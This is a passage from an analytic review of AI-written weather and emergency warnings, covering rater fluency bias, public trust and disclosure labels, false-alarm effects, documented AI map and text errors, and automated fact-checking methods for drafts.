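Despite its name, the measure does not show that fluency caused a rater to miss errors. A rater who was tired, had no data or did not understand knots could also get 0.39. To test whether fluency was the cause, a researcher would have to change only the fluency of the texts. If the same rater saw plainly worded versions of the six texts and again gave the accurate ones 5, 4 and 4, but gave the inaccurate ones 4, 3 and 2, FF would fall to 0.11. With many more texts and raters, a drop like that would be good evidence that the fluent wording had hidden the errors.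 Taillandier and colleagues propose the measure but report no values for it.

FF also doesn't measure leniency. A rater who gives every accurate text a 5 and every inaccurate one a 4 has a perfect FF of 0, but an office that sends out anything rated 4 or higher would send out all the inaccurate texts.

### Raters with and without the source forecast

The meaning of raters' mistakes depends on whether they could check the text against the source forecast. A rater who accepts "easing by midnight" without seeing the forecast has not been careless, because nothing available would have exposed the error. Such raters should be expected to distinguish accurate texts from inaccurate ones poorly, with or without fluency bias. Raters who have the forecast and still accept the phrase have failed to check it, possibly because the tone of the text made checking seem unnecessary.

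| Study | Text | What raters had to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Vogel and colleagues | Trivia statements | Nothing |
| Nahar and colleagues | Answers to general questions | Nothing |
| Hosking and colleagues | Summaries, product descriptions, how-to guides | The request, with any article or product details in it |
| Bulian and colleagues | Answers about climate change | AI critiques with passages from Wikipedia |
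| Gonella and colleagues | Warnings | Official guidance on what people should do |

Hosking and colleagues' result on inconsistencies is the most relevant to people who check warnings. The workers could see the request that the text was supposed to follow, but they missed more misrepresentations of it when the wording was assertive. People checking a warning need the source forecast on the screen, but that may not be enough.

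Hardly any of this research used warnings. The SumTime and Belz experiments used real marine forecasts, and the forecast file for 5 October 2000 includes a thunderstorm warning, but Belz's generators wrote only about the wind. Gonella and colleagues did use warnings, and their raters seldom preferred the calm but flawed ones. That is reassuring about bad advice when raters can compare it with a better message, but someone approving a single draft has no such comparison. The result also doesn't cover warnings that give the wrong place or hour. None of the experiments on tone used forecasters or emergency managers as raters, although they would have the source forecast and do the checking in practice.

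## Experiments on how the public responds to AI-written alerts

Forecasters and emergency managers can correct a warning before it goes out, but the public sees it afterward, usually without the source forecast, and has to decide whether to act. Researchers measure the public's response by asking people how credible a message is, asking what they would do, or observing what they do. The results can differ, since a person without a car may believe an evacuation order and still stay at home. Research on AI-written messages has relied almost entirely on the first two measures.

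### An alert with the wrong shelter address

Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University designed the experiment that comes closest to testing how people respond to a factual error in an alert. In their plan, 420 people from a densely populated, disaster-prone community browse a simulated social media feed containing a post that warns of an approaching hurricane, tells people to evacuate and names a shelter. Participants are randomly assigned to four groups, which differ only in whether the post is attributed to AI or a human and whether the shelter's address and route are correct. They then rate the post's credibility and how likely they would be to follow it, share it or help others.

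The abstract, for a conference in July 2025, describes all this in the future tense and gives no results. The researchers expected people to find the AI alerts less credible, and to lose more trust after a mistake by AI than after one by a human. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* gives some support to the second prediction. It reports four experiments in which people generalized more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. But that paper is about AI in consumer services, so it doesn't show that the prediction holds for alerts.

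The researchers also chose a mistake that local people would easily recognize, so their results could show how people react to an error they notice, but not how many would miss one like "easing by midnight".

No published experiment appears to have changed one fact in an AI-written warning while keeping the rest of the wording the same. Gonella and colleagues' raters compared good advice with flawed advice, but those messages also differed in wording. *An error management approach to the human alarm system* compared correct and incorrect news about life-threatening risks, with 506 participants, but did not vary whether AI had written it. So nobody can yet quantify how much a wrong town or hour in a fluent alert changes what people believe or do.

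### Facebook messages in Austin

A city-funded study at the University of Texas at Austin compared AI-written and human-written messages. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, the team first surveyed residents who speak Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about weather emergencies, trust in government and AI. In February 2025, a month when freezes were likely, it ran emergency preparedness ads on Facebook, some written by AI and some by people, and analyzed clicks, comments and likes. The AI-written ads caused more concern, and viewers often perceived them as more credible, but the human-written ads made viewers feel safer.

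The article gives no sample size, prints none of the ads and doesn't say whether viewers knew which ones AI had written. If they knew, the result reflects their opinion of AI as well as the ads' wording. The article also doesn't explain how the team measured credibility, which clicks and likes can't show. Facebook's software helps determine who sees each ad, so the AI-written ads may have reached different people than the others did.

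Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, argues that concern may be useful because people who feel safe may not prepare. That is reasonable if the concern matches the danger, but an ad that exaggerated the risk would also score well on concern. The team also had trouble with translation because the software handled regional variants and words with no English equivalent poorly. A reader who finds the Vietnamese version credible usually can't tell whether it still matches the English.

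### Better wording, less trusted source

Researchers have to vary the real author and the stated author independently to separate the effect of wording from the effect of knowing that AI wrote a text. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar experiment by Ji and Zhang, who used texts that debunk false health claims. Readers found the AI-written texts more persuasive than the human-written ones, logically and emotionally, but rated their source as less credible. An "AI-written" label made texts by either author less persuasive. An agency that used AI to improve its wording could therefore gain trust from the wording but lose some by disclosing the AI's role. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) also found that the real author and the label each affected how much people trusted health information.

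Other experiments kept the wording fixed and changed only the stated source. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labeling an article about a public policy proposal as AI-written made it seem less accurate but had few other effects. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes an experiment in which 447 journalism and communication students found a company's crisis message more credible when it was attributed to a human.

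This penalty is far from universal. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review of 47 studies, found 28 that reported how naming AI as the author affected credibility. Most of the 28 found no effect or one that depended on circumstances such as the topic. Florida State University's *SCOM Assistant Professor Publishes Article on AI-Scripted Responses to Crises* describes an experiment in which people did not necessarily mind AI-written crisis statements, even when they were labeled as such.

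When labels have an effect, it is usually modest, and it is smaller for measures closer to what people actually do. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with AI-generated images. Labels lowered belief in the images' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and people's stated willingness to share them by 0.15 and 0.11. A drop of 0.25 would move an average person to about the 40th percentile of people who saw no label.

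*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar gap among people who had discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A plain notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Notices about its flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did little to stop its advice from influencing people.

Leaving out the label may not prevent the loss of trust. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, people who suspected that an image was AI-generated, or weren't sure, trusted its source about as little as people who saw a label. But the study didn't assign people to be suspicious, so those who were may have been less trusting to begin with.

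An AI disclosure label also doesn't indicate whether a text is correct. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment with 433 people in which labels lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones. If labels had the same effect on hazard warnings, people would trust a correct flood warning less and an incorrect one more.

### Disclosure with human oversight

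By contrast, Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes a project in which clear disclosure of AI use increased the public's trust, especially when the message emphasized human oversight. The project, supported by the Page Center at Penn State, surveyed communication professionals and the general public in the United States and Britain. Members of the public wanted to know when AI had helped to create a crisis message. People with more trust in AI also trusted the organization more in Britain and were more willing to pass messages on in the United States.

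Cheng gives no sample sizes or effect sizes and doesn't reproduce the messages, so it is hard to weigh this finding against the experiments on labels. Both findings could be correct, because "AI drafted this and a forecaster checked it" gives people more information than "AI-written". People may also say they value openness and still rate a text lower once they learn that AI wrote it.

Among the professionals, those who used AI more often worried more about errors when public safety was at stake. Cheng's team recommends that a human expert review every AI-generated message for accuracy, ethics and empathy. But announcing a review would presumably raise trust even if the reviewer missed an error such as a wrong county. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, people checking texts missed more errors when the wording was assertive.

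### When AI and officials disagree

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted government warnings more than AI ones. When the government and AI warnings agreed, participants' trust and their intention to take protective action both rose. When the warnings conflicted, participants tended to follow the higher-level one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

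This tendency would protect people from an assistant that plays down an official warning, but only if they also see the warning itself. It would also lead people to follow an assistant that exaggerates.

Agreement between AI and expert warnings may also add less than it seems to. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, ran a survey experiment with 619 people in China. AI and expert warnings each had a significant effect on preparedness, but their combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two. Bian and colleagues attribute this to information fatigue. A simpler explanation is that a second warning with the same content gives people little reason to do more than they already planned.

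### What people do

None of these experiments observed people during an emergency. A field experiment on conventional warnings did, and its results suggest caution about ratings. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* randomly assigned participants, as threatening weather approached, to receive warnings that described only the weather, such as the wind speed, or warnings that also described its likely impacts. The fuller warnings did not lead more people to change their behavior, but more people responded when less time was left before the event. If that holds generally, a warning that gives a storm's arrival time as three hours too late could weaken the response by making the danger seem further off.

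Phone records give a larger but less direct view. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, used anonymized data from 580,000 devices during the wildfires of February 2024 in Valparaíso, Chile, which killed 137 people. They compared the number of phones connected to each tower with the usual number at that hour:

index = (phones now − usual phones) ÷ (phones now + usual phones)

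The index is 0 when the number of phones is normal and −1 when every phone has gone. A value of −0.47 means that about 64% of the phones were missing, not 47%, because the index is not a percentage. The table converts the lowest average values after the first alert to percentages.

| Income level of the area | Phones missing where no alert went | Phones missing where the alert went |
|---|---|---|
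| Low | 64% | 93% |
| Medium | 72% | 89% |
| High | 90% | 96% |

The alert seems to have made the most difference in low-income areas, while people in high-income areas left in almost equal numbers with or without it. Elejalde and colleagues warn that people who leave unnecessarily can block the roads for those who need to leave. An AI-written alert that named too large an area could add to that traffic, although the Chilean data can't show by how much.

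The data also can't separate the effects of the alerts from those of the fire. Phone activity became unusual shortly before the first alert, probably because people could already see smoke or were calling one another, and a tower damaged by the fire would also lose connections. The first alert of the second day had no visible overall effect. Elejalde and colleagues take this as a sign of alert fatigue, but the danger may also have changed overnight.

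### The cost of false alarms

If software sent out false warnings, people might stop responding to real ones. No study has measured this for AI-written text. The nearest evidence is about US tornado warnings. About three quarters of these are false alarms, because forecasters cannot yet predict tornadoes well enough.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by phone within about a month of 17 severe weather events. They compared what people had done with their county's false-alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings that no tornado followed. For each extra percentage point in the ratio, the log odds of taking any protective action fell by 0.020. A county with a ratio 10 points higher would therefore have 18% lower odds of any protective action (e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82) and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than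 doing nothing.

Yet most of these people thought false alarms were rare. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. The actual ratio also did not predict the ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors. People may learn from false alarms without being able to report them. But the 804 people lived in only 17 places, so another difference between those places could explain the result. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

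A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Participants estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The true ratio did not predict whether they reported taking action. Imprecise data alone can't easily explain the difference from Trainor and colleagues' result. By a rough calculation from the published p-values, the 95% ranges allow the odds of reported action to fall by at most 3% for each 10-point rise in the true ratio in one pair of surveys, and by at most 6% in the other. However, the two studies differed in their samples and in when they asked the questions, and 30% of Lim and colleagues' participants lived in counties where every tornado warning had been a false alarm.

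People in these surveys didn't seem to resent false alarms. Their relief and gratitude rose when a tornado they had been warned about didn't appear. A false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, 58% said, though 38% said they would second-guess it.

Newer studies from Japan also disagree. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu. The false alarm ratio they perceived was unrelated to the actual one, but people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found no significant effect on any protective action during a 2023 storm among 419 residents of Chiba, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

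In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter examined deaths and injuries rather than survey responses. They found that US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, but they did not observe whether people there had ignored warnings.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much false warnings from software would reduce public response. Suppose a county has had 100 tornado warnings, 75 of them false alarms. Software would have to add 25 false warnings to raise the false alarm ratio from 75% to 80%. If 70% of people would have acted before, Trainor and colleagues' result implies that about 68% would act afterwards, while Lim and colleagues' implies no drop. The same 25 warnings would have a larger effect where false alarms are rare. They would raise a ratio of 10% to 28%, and if Trainor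 and colleagues' tornado result applied there, the share of people acting would fall from 70% to about 62%.

An occasional false tornado warning, then, probably reduces future trust only a little. The estimate leaves out texts that understate a danger, which can lead to people being hurt in that storm. Such texts may also damage trust, since Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's stated willingness to respond.

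The reason for a false alarm may also matter. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't reduce people's response if they understand the reason for the warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a justified warning for an event that didn't happen, and 35% described an unjustified warning. A warning for a town that a language model added by mistake fits the second description, whereas a warning for a storm that weakens before it arrives fits the first.

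After an alert, agencies can explain what happened, though Trainor and colleagues noted that US forecasters had no regular way of doing so. In *Are we safe yet*, an online experiment with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, follow-up messages after an emergency alert reduced fear and anger and made the agencies seem more credible. The scenarios were an earthquake, a bomb threat and a wildfire, and none involved an alert that should not have been sent.

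## Reported errors in public weather and emergency communication

Faulty AI-made weather messages have also reached the public outside experiments. Three cases came to light in 2026, two involving images and one a set of text messages. The publishers in all three were trying to inform people, unlike the makers of deliberate fakes. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) reports that fakes of this kind, AI-generated videos of giant waves, drew huge audiences after a tsunami alert in July 2025. The US programme that translates official warnings differs from the three cases because an agency uses AI there every day and has described how.

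### An image: invented towns in Idaho

In January 2026 the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, with the words "Hold onto your hats!" The map showed a 10% chance of high winds in a town called Orangeotild and placed Whata Bod, just to the south, outside the stronger gusts. Neither place exists, and neither do several others on the map, according to Mellen's Washington Post report *‘Whata Bod’*.

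A spokesperson said the office had used AI to draw the base map on which it displayed the forecast. The wind forecast may therefore have been right, but the service did not release the data behind it for comparison. The map had invented place names and other geographical errors, so even a correct 10% would have been little use to someone who could not tell which place it applied to.

The National Weather Service office deleted its post of the map, which was for a Saturday forecast, on the following Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. The service told reporters that it had corrected the map quickly, but if the forecast covered only that weekend, the correction came too late for anyone to use. According to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*, the replacement also looked AI-generated but had fewer mistakes.

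The office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a wind map with misspelled towns the previous November. The service did not confirm that AI had made the map, but it had the Google Gemini logo in the corner. The spokesperson said the service does not commonly use generative AI in its public material but does not forbid it. John Sokich, who worked at the service for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products and that leaving the label off these maps was probably an oversight.

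Nobody has documented physical harm from the Idaho map. OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns*, an entry in an AI incident database, lists harm only to reputation and the public interest. It states that the map eroded trust, but the entry's text is AI-generated and cites no measurement of trust. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, pointed out that the forecast winds were fairly mild and doubted that anyone would use generative AI for a high-impact event.

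### An image: the sting jet

In October 2026, as Hurricane Isaias threatened the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect graphic of where a "sting jet" might strike. A sting jet is a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends inside some storms. The manager had made the graphic with a chatbot.

Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard the story from a meteorologist who had recognized the problem. Myers told Bittle that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in that county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate". That could mean the graphic put the wind in the wrong place, exaggerated its speed, or presented as a forecast something that no forecaster had predicted.

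The account is second-hand. Bittle says Isaias made landfall as a Category 3 hurricane, but CBS News reported it as Category 2 in *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall on Gulf Coast as Category 2 storm* (2026). There appears to be no record of a correction to the graphic or of any harm from it.

The danger the manager wanted to convey was real. On 9 October, official forecasts warned of "significantly stronger winds" west of the eye that night, especially in Baldwin and Mobile counties, according to Gulf Coast Media's *Hurricane Isaias update* (2026). Some of the most destructive winds did strike west of the centre, and *Isaias and the mysterious sting jet* (Hudson, 2026) discusses whether a sting jet caused them.

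After the storm, a resident looking back at the graphic might conclude that it had been accurate, even if it misstated the source forecast. The sting jet error was also harder to catch than the nonexistent town of Whata Bod, since it took a meteorologist to recognize it, while anyone could check for the town in a road atlas.

### Prose: rainstorm texts in China

In the third case, a public service platform in China texted residents an erroneous "care reminder" about extreme rain, and members of the public reported it to the weather authorities. Investigators found that the platform had never checked with the local weather service. Its software had used AI to gather scattered information from the web, write the notices and send them automatically. These details come from 王 (2026), *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处* ("Platform disciplined for recklessly sending AI-generated rainstorm warnings"), a Beijing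 News report based on a statement from the China Meteorological Administration.

The administration said the texts differed enormously from the official forecast. It did not publish the texts or the forecast, or name the platform, so nobody else can judge whether the software generated a false report of rain, attributed another city's rain to the wrong place or repeated an old warning. All of these errors are possible when a program writes from web pages. The platform's software resembled the assistants without alert data in Fadurudeen's replay, except that it sent its guesses to people who had not asked for them.

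Officials summoned the person in charge of the platform, ordered the platform to stop and to delete what it had published, and demanded an explanation and a schedule for fixing the problem. Deleting a notice from a website keeps new readers from finding it but doesn't correct a text message that people have already read, and the administration did not mention sending those people a follow-up.

The evidence of harm is weak here too. The administration said that the texts could easily cause unnecessary panic and had a bad effect on society, but gave no example of anyone who panicked or changed plans. It is also not neutral, because Chinese law lets only official weather stations issue public forecasts and severe weather warnings, with fines of up to 50,000 yuan for violations. A platform that sent an accurate warning would also have broken this rule, so a violation doesn't show that a warning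 was wrong. The same report mentions bloggers suspected of breaking the rule by posting AI predictions of Typhoon Bavi's path, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

The administration addresses errors more directly in its advice to companies. Anyone who uses AI to prepare weather content must check it against official data and state which station issued the forecast and when. Readers could then look up the original forecast, which recipients of the rainstorm texts could not easily do.

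### Prose: the US translation programme

About 68.8 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home. Bilingual forecasters used to translate warnings on top of their normal duties, but many offices had no bilingual forecasters. The National Weather Service began its AI translation programme in 2021 and now works with the company LILT. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme and was written by a team that includes staff of both organizations.

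The software learned from forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, who have translated weather bulletins for decades. During a nine-month pilot, the model drafted each sentence of a hurricane bulletin, a forecaster corrected it, and the model revised the rest of the sentence to fit. A second reviewer approved the result, and the software stored it. When the same English sentence came up again, the software reused the approved translation. Forecasters had an hour to make changes before the bulletin went out.

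This cut the time needed to translate a public advisory on a tropical storm from between 45 minutes and an hour to 5 to 7 minutes by 2023. LILT's measure of "word prediction accuracy" rose from an estimated 65% before training to 99%. The measure is based on how closely the model's suggestions matched the translators' final wording. Translators may leave a suggestion in place because it is already on the screen, so 99% is not exactly the share of words that were right.

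Urgent warnings can't wait for human review, because a thunderstorm warning may expire before an hour-long review is finished. A tool called Instant Translate reuses approved sentences where it can and generates the rest. The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations* explains to the public that an office issues a product in English, the model translates it automatically, and the translation appears in near real time. People have reviewed much of the text that the model learned from, but no one checks the translated warning before it is published.

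LILT's specialists removed more than 9,000 instances of inconsistent phrasing, outdated terms and similar faults from about 44,000 sentences of training text. Many came from small human errors or from changes over the years in San Juan's preferred translations, so the figure is not an error rate for published warnings. San Juan had translated "thunderstorm" as "tronada", which was correct but which many readers would not have understood. The Cuban and Mexican staff whom the team consulted did not recognize the word, and the model now uses "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta".

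LILT does not calculate its accuracy score for Instant Translate, so the weather service checks the unreviewed output by having a separate, untrained model translate each text back into English. A program then compares the result with the original. The researchers illustrate this with the title "Tropical Weather Outlook".

| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Perspectiva sobre las Condiciones del Tiempo en el Trópico | Aperçu des conditions météorologiques tropicales |
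| Machine translation | The same | Prévisions météorologiques tropicales |
| Back into English | Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics | Tropical weather forecast |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU, 0–100; over 50 is good) | 6.6 | 0 |
| Estimated closeness in meaning (COMET, 0–1; over 0.7 is good) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Edits per 100 words (TER; under 30 is good) | 200 | 33 |

The Spanish is identical to the human translation, but it did worse on two of these three scores than the French, which turned an outlook into a forecast. The Spanish has a higher edit rate because its seven-word back translation needs six edits to match the three-word original, and 6 ÷ 3 is 200%. The French needs one edit, or 33%.

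Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues deliberately chose a very short phrase, and they warn that such phrases get misleadingly low scores. With longer sentences, the scores can be misleadingly high. Suppose a 20-word warning comes back perfect except that "9 pm" has become "6 pm", with the hour counted as one word in the middle of the sentence. The edit rate is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, and the BLEU score is about 86. Both are well within the good range, even though the time is wrong by three hours. A person who read the back translation beside the original would still see the error, so the back translation is probably more valuable than the scores.

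Readers can also report problems by clicking a thumbs-down, which sends the translation to a human reviewer. Under the website's disclaimer about omissions and errors, "the English text is always the authorized version", which is of limited help to someone who does not read English. The researchers note that a translation with a missing passage may still read fluently, so users might not notice the gap. They have not yet analysed the ratings, and the programme has published no error rate for its translations.

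The paper describes only one mistranslated warning in detail. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted its key messages in Spanish on Facebook, correctly using "marejada ciclónica" for storm surge. Facebook's automatic translation showed some English speakers "cyclonic dizziness" instead. Commenters reacted with a mix of alarm and amusement. The agency had no control over how Facebook translated its post.

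### Four weeks without translations

The automated translations stopped when the translation contract lapsed at the start of April 2025. Miami New Times (2025) reported that the contract was worth nearly $6 million over five years, with an option to renew each spring. The weather service confirmed the pause to PBS News (*National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages*, 2025). On 24 April, its parent agency announced that the contract was back in force and translations should resume by 28 April (Eos, 2025).

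Flash floods hit parts of Louisiana during the gap in translation, and Grist called the month a test of how communities would manage without the service, though nobody had set up a way to measure the results. O'Malley (2025) reported in *National Weather Service no longer translating products* that experts warned people might miss life-saving information. There appears to be no published count of people who did.

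The service had replaced manual translation, which it called labour-intensive and unsustainable, with AI. During the interruption in April 2025, people who read only Vietnamese often had either a warning in English or no warning at all. An occasional wrong word would have to be very harmful to be worse than that, although a wrong instruction about whether to leave or stay could be.

### The case for AI drafting

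Emergency-management experts make a similar argument about warnings in English. Bittle reports that many emergency managers are poor at writing alerts and slow to send them because they fall into jargon and leave out things they assume people know. The finding that only 8.5% of US phone alerts had all five recommended parts supports this. The warning researcher Jeannette Sutton adds that managers too often have to type the message into an empty box, according to Creative Good's *Disaster alerts reveal a better way to design tech*. This is hard for someone who seldom writes alerts and has only minutes to act.

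Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give an example from a simulated county, where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. The alert announces an "ERZ" for "sectors 7A & 7B, generally N of Highway 54 & W of I-49" and tells everyone there to "initiate SIP protocols". Few residents would know that SIP means shelter in place. A language model could easily produce something clearer, such as this invented version:

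> Poisonous gas is leaking from a derailed train. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors now and stay there. Do not try to drive away.

The rewritten alert is much clearer, but it may be wrong. In the original, the sectors lie "generally" north of the highway, so part of one may lie to the south. A family in that part would have trouble understanding the original's jargon, but they would conclude from the rewrite that they are outside the danger area. To fix this, the writer needs a map of the sectors.

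The same goes for missing facts. If a manager forgets to say when people should act, recipients may notice and look for the answer elsewhere. A model instructed to write a complete alert may supply a time itself, so recipients can't tell that it was missing. Some of the experts' arguments also support simpler tools. The ready-made phrases in *The Warning Lexicon* deal with jargon, and a form with five labelled boxes would prompt managers for the missing parts. A language model can also write quickly about events that no template covers, and in other languages.

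The errors of 2026 are weak evidence against the kind of drafting the experts have in mind, in which a model rewords an alert whose facts a person has already settled. In Idaho the AI drew a background map, in Alabama it made a graphic, and in China it had no official forecast to work from. The translation programme comes closest to that task because it starts from a finished official text, but it has had years of preparation that a county office with a chatbot has not.

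### What case reports cannot show

No one knows how many AI-made maps, graphics and alerts went out without a mistake in the same period, so an error rate can't be calculated from these cases. The cases are also a biased sample of the errors, because they include only those that someone noticed.

| Case | Form | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho map | Image | Names of towns that do not exist |
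| Sting jet | Image | A meteorologist's knowledge |
| Chinese rainstorm texts | Prose | Complaints from the public, then a comparison with the official forecast |
| Facebook's translation | Prose | A phrase that made no sense |

"Whata Bod" and "cyclonic dizziness" are absurd enough for anyone to spot and funny enough for people to share. A warning that ends at midnight when the forecast runs to 3 am is harder to notice and gives people little reason to pass it on. This difference could distort the public record of errors. If, to use invented numbers, AI-made posts contained 2 invented towns and 20 plausible but wrong times, and readers noticed and reported 90% of the towns and 5% of the times, they would report an average of 1.8 invented towns and 1 wrong time. News coverage based on those reports would make invented towns look like the more common problem, even though the posts contained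 ten times as many wrong times.

The lack of documented harm is just as hard to interpret. To document harm, someone would have to find a person who made a bad decision, establish that the message caused it, and know that the message was wrong. Nobody appears to have surveyed the residents who got the rainstorm texts. Researchers can learn more about trust from controlled experiments, but hardly any have tested a factual error in an alert.

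The translation programme could measure its error rate because its prototype dashboard stores each original sentence beside its translation. Bilingual forecasters could check a random sample of published warnings, including ones no reader complained about, and count the errors in places, times and instructions.

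## Which checks catch factual errors before a warning goes out

To stop an error, an office has to find it between the draft and the release, sometimes within a minute or two. Checking a sample of published translations would show how often they are wrong, but only after people had received them. Telling the model to be careful is not enough. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, an instruction to disclose missing alert data did not reduce false reassurance. An office can instead restrict what the model writes, have software compare the draft with the source forecast, ask a second model to look for errors, or have a person check the draft. Researchers have measured most of these checks, but mainly on basketball reports and restaurant descriptions, so the results are a better guide to which errors a check misses than to how many it would catch in a weather office.

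### Locked fields and templates

With locked fields, a program copies the amount, place, times and instruction from the record, and the model writes only the words around them, so it can't change those details. A full template also fixes the surrounding words, so the model writes nothing.

Locked fields protect only their own contents. In "Rain from 6 pm to 3 am, easing by midnight", the program could copy 6 pm and 3 am correctly and the model could still invent "easing by midnight".

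Templates don't guarantee a faithful text either. *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) compared 15 programs that turn lists of facts, about subjects such as films and scientists, into sentences. Annotators marked missing, added and repeated content in 30 texts from each program. The three programs built on rules or templates averaged 32 errors each, ten trained neural models averaged 43, and two prompted LLMs (GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) averaged 48. Most of the gap between the first two groups comes from two poor neural models, as the other eight averaged 35.

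These totals are rough because only one person annotated each text and a single missing fact could count as three omissions. But more than half of the errors from rules and templates were additions. A template adds an unsupported claim whenever its fixed wording goes beyond the data. For example, a flood template might always end with "roads will be impassable", even when the forecast contains nothing about roads.

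### Comparing each value with the record

Software can also check a draft after the model writes it. In a field comparison, a program extracts each number, place, time and action, identifies what it refers to, and checks it against the record. Identifying what each item refers to is the hardest step. A program that only looks for matching numbers would pass "Expect more than 80 mm, with a 30% chance of 40 to 60 mm" because it contains every number in the rainfall record, even though the two amounts are swapped.

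Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report a contest between similar checkers. Four teams looked for errors in 30 computer-written basketball reports, in which human annotators had already found 622. One team entered its software both alone and with a person who reviewed the software's marks and added others.

| Checker | All errors found | Marks that were right | Wrong numbers found | Wrong names found | Wrong words found | Misleading context found |
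|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim lookup in the game data | 8% | 31% | 21% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Rules and classifiers | 50% | 33% | 44% | 59% | 36% | 0% |
| Rules, a classifier and human-written reports | 52% | 49% | 70% | 36% | 35% | 0% |
| Data turned into sentences, then a trained language model | 69% | 76% | 78% | 75% | 51% | 0% |
| Rules and classifiers, plus one person | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% | 68% | 75% |

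The claim lookup, which is the closest to a pure field comparison, performed worst. "Names" here include places and days of the week, so they cover much of the important information in a warning.

No software found any cases of misleading context, where a statement is literally true but implies something false. One example mentioned a player's 15 points right after describing the opposing team, which implied that he played for it. A warning could mislead in the same way if it said "Heavy rain will hit the eastern valleys. Gusts will reach 60 mph" when the record lists the gusts for the coast.

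All of the automatic checkers missed the same 84 errors, or 14% of the total. Only 27 of these were simple, such as a player's name attached to someone else's statistics. Another 26 involved comparisons, such as a team "out-scoring" its opponents 28–28. Thomson and Reiter point out that such errors could make up a larger share of the total as generators make fewer simple ones.

Warnings should be easier to check than basketball reports, because they are shorter and their records have fewer fields. But a checking program still has to recognize different ways of saying the same thing. The Galician detector counted harmless synonyms as omissions, and Fadurudeen's search for word patterns missed most cases of false reassurance.

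The comparison also has to run in both directions. Checking every value in the draft against the record can expose additions and changes, but finding an omission, such as the 30% chance, requires checking that each item in the record appears in the draft.

### Testing whether each fact follows

Some of these problems disappear if the software compares meanings instead of values. A textual entailment model takes two passages and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used one to check generated text in three steps:

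1. A template turns each item of data into a plain sentence.
2. To find omissions, the model takes the whole draft as true and tests whether each of these sentences follows from it.
3. To find additions, the model takes all the data sentences as true and tests whether the draft follows from them.

In one example, the data described a restaurant called Blue Spice as a pub by the river, and the text invited readers to bring their children to Blue Spice in the riverside area. The model gave a 97% probability that the location followed from the text, but only 4% for "Blue Spice is a pub", so it reported an omission. It gave an 11% probability that the text followed from the data, because the data didn't mention children.

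On text from one restaurant-description program, the check found 95% of the faulty texts and agreed with experts on 98% of all texts. On descriptions written by people, it found only 63% of the faulty ones and agreed with experts on 70%. LLMs vary their wording more than that older program did, so the results on human-written text may be a better guide to how the check would perform on LLM-written warnings. The model also had trouble with interpretation, such as when a text described a price under £20 as "cheap". It could have the same trouble when a warning describes 60 mm of rain as "heavy rain".

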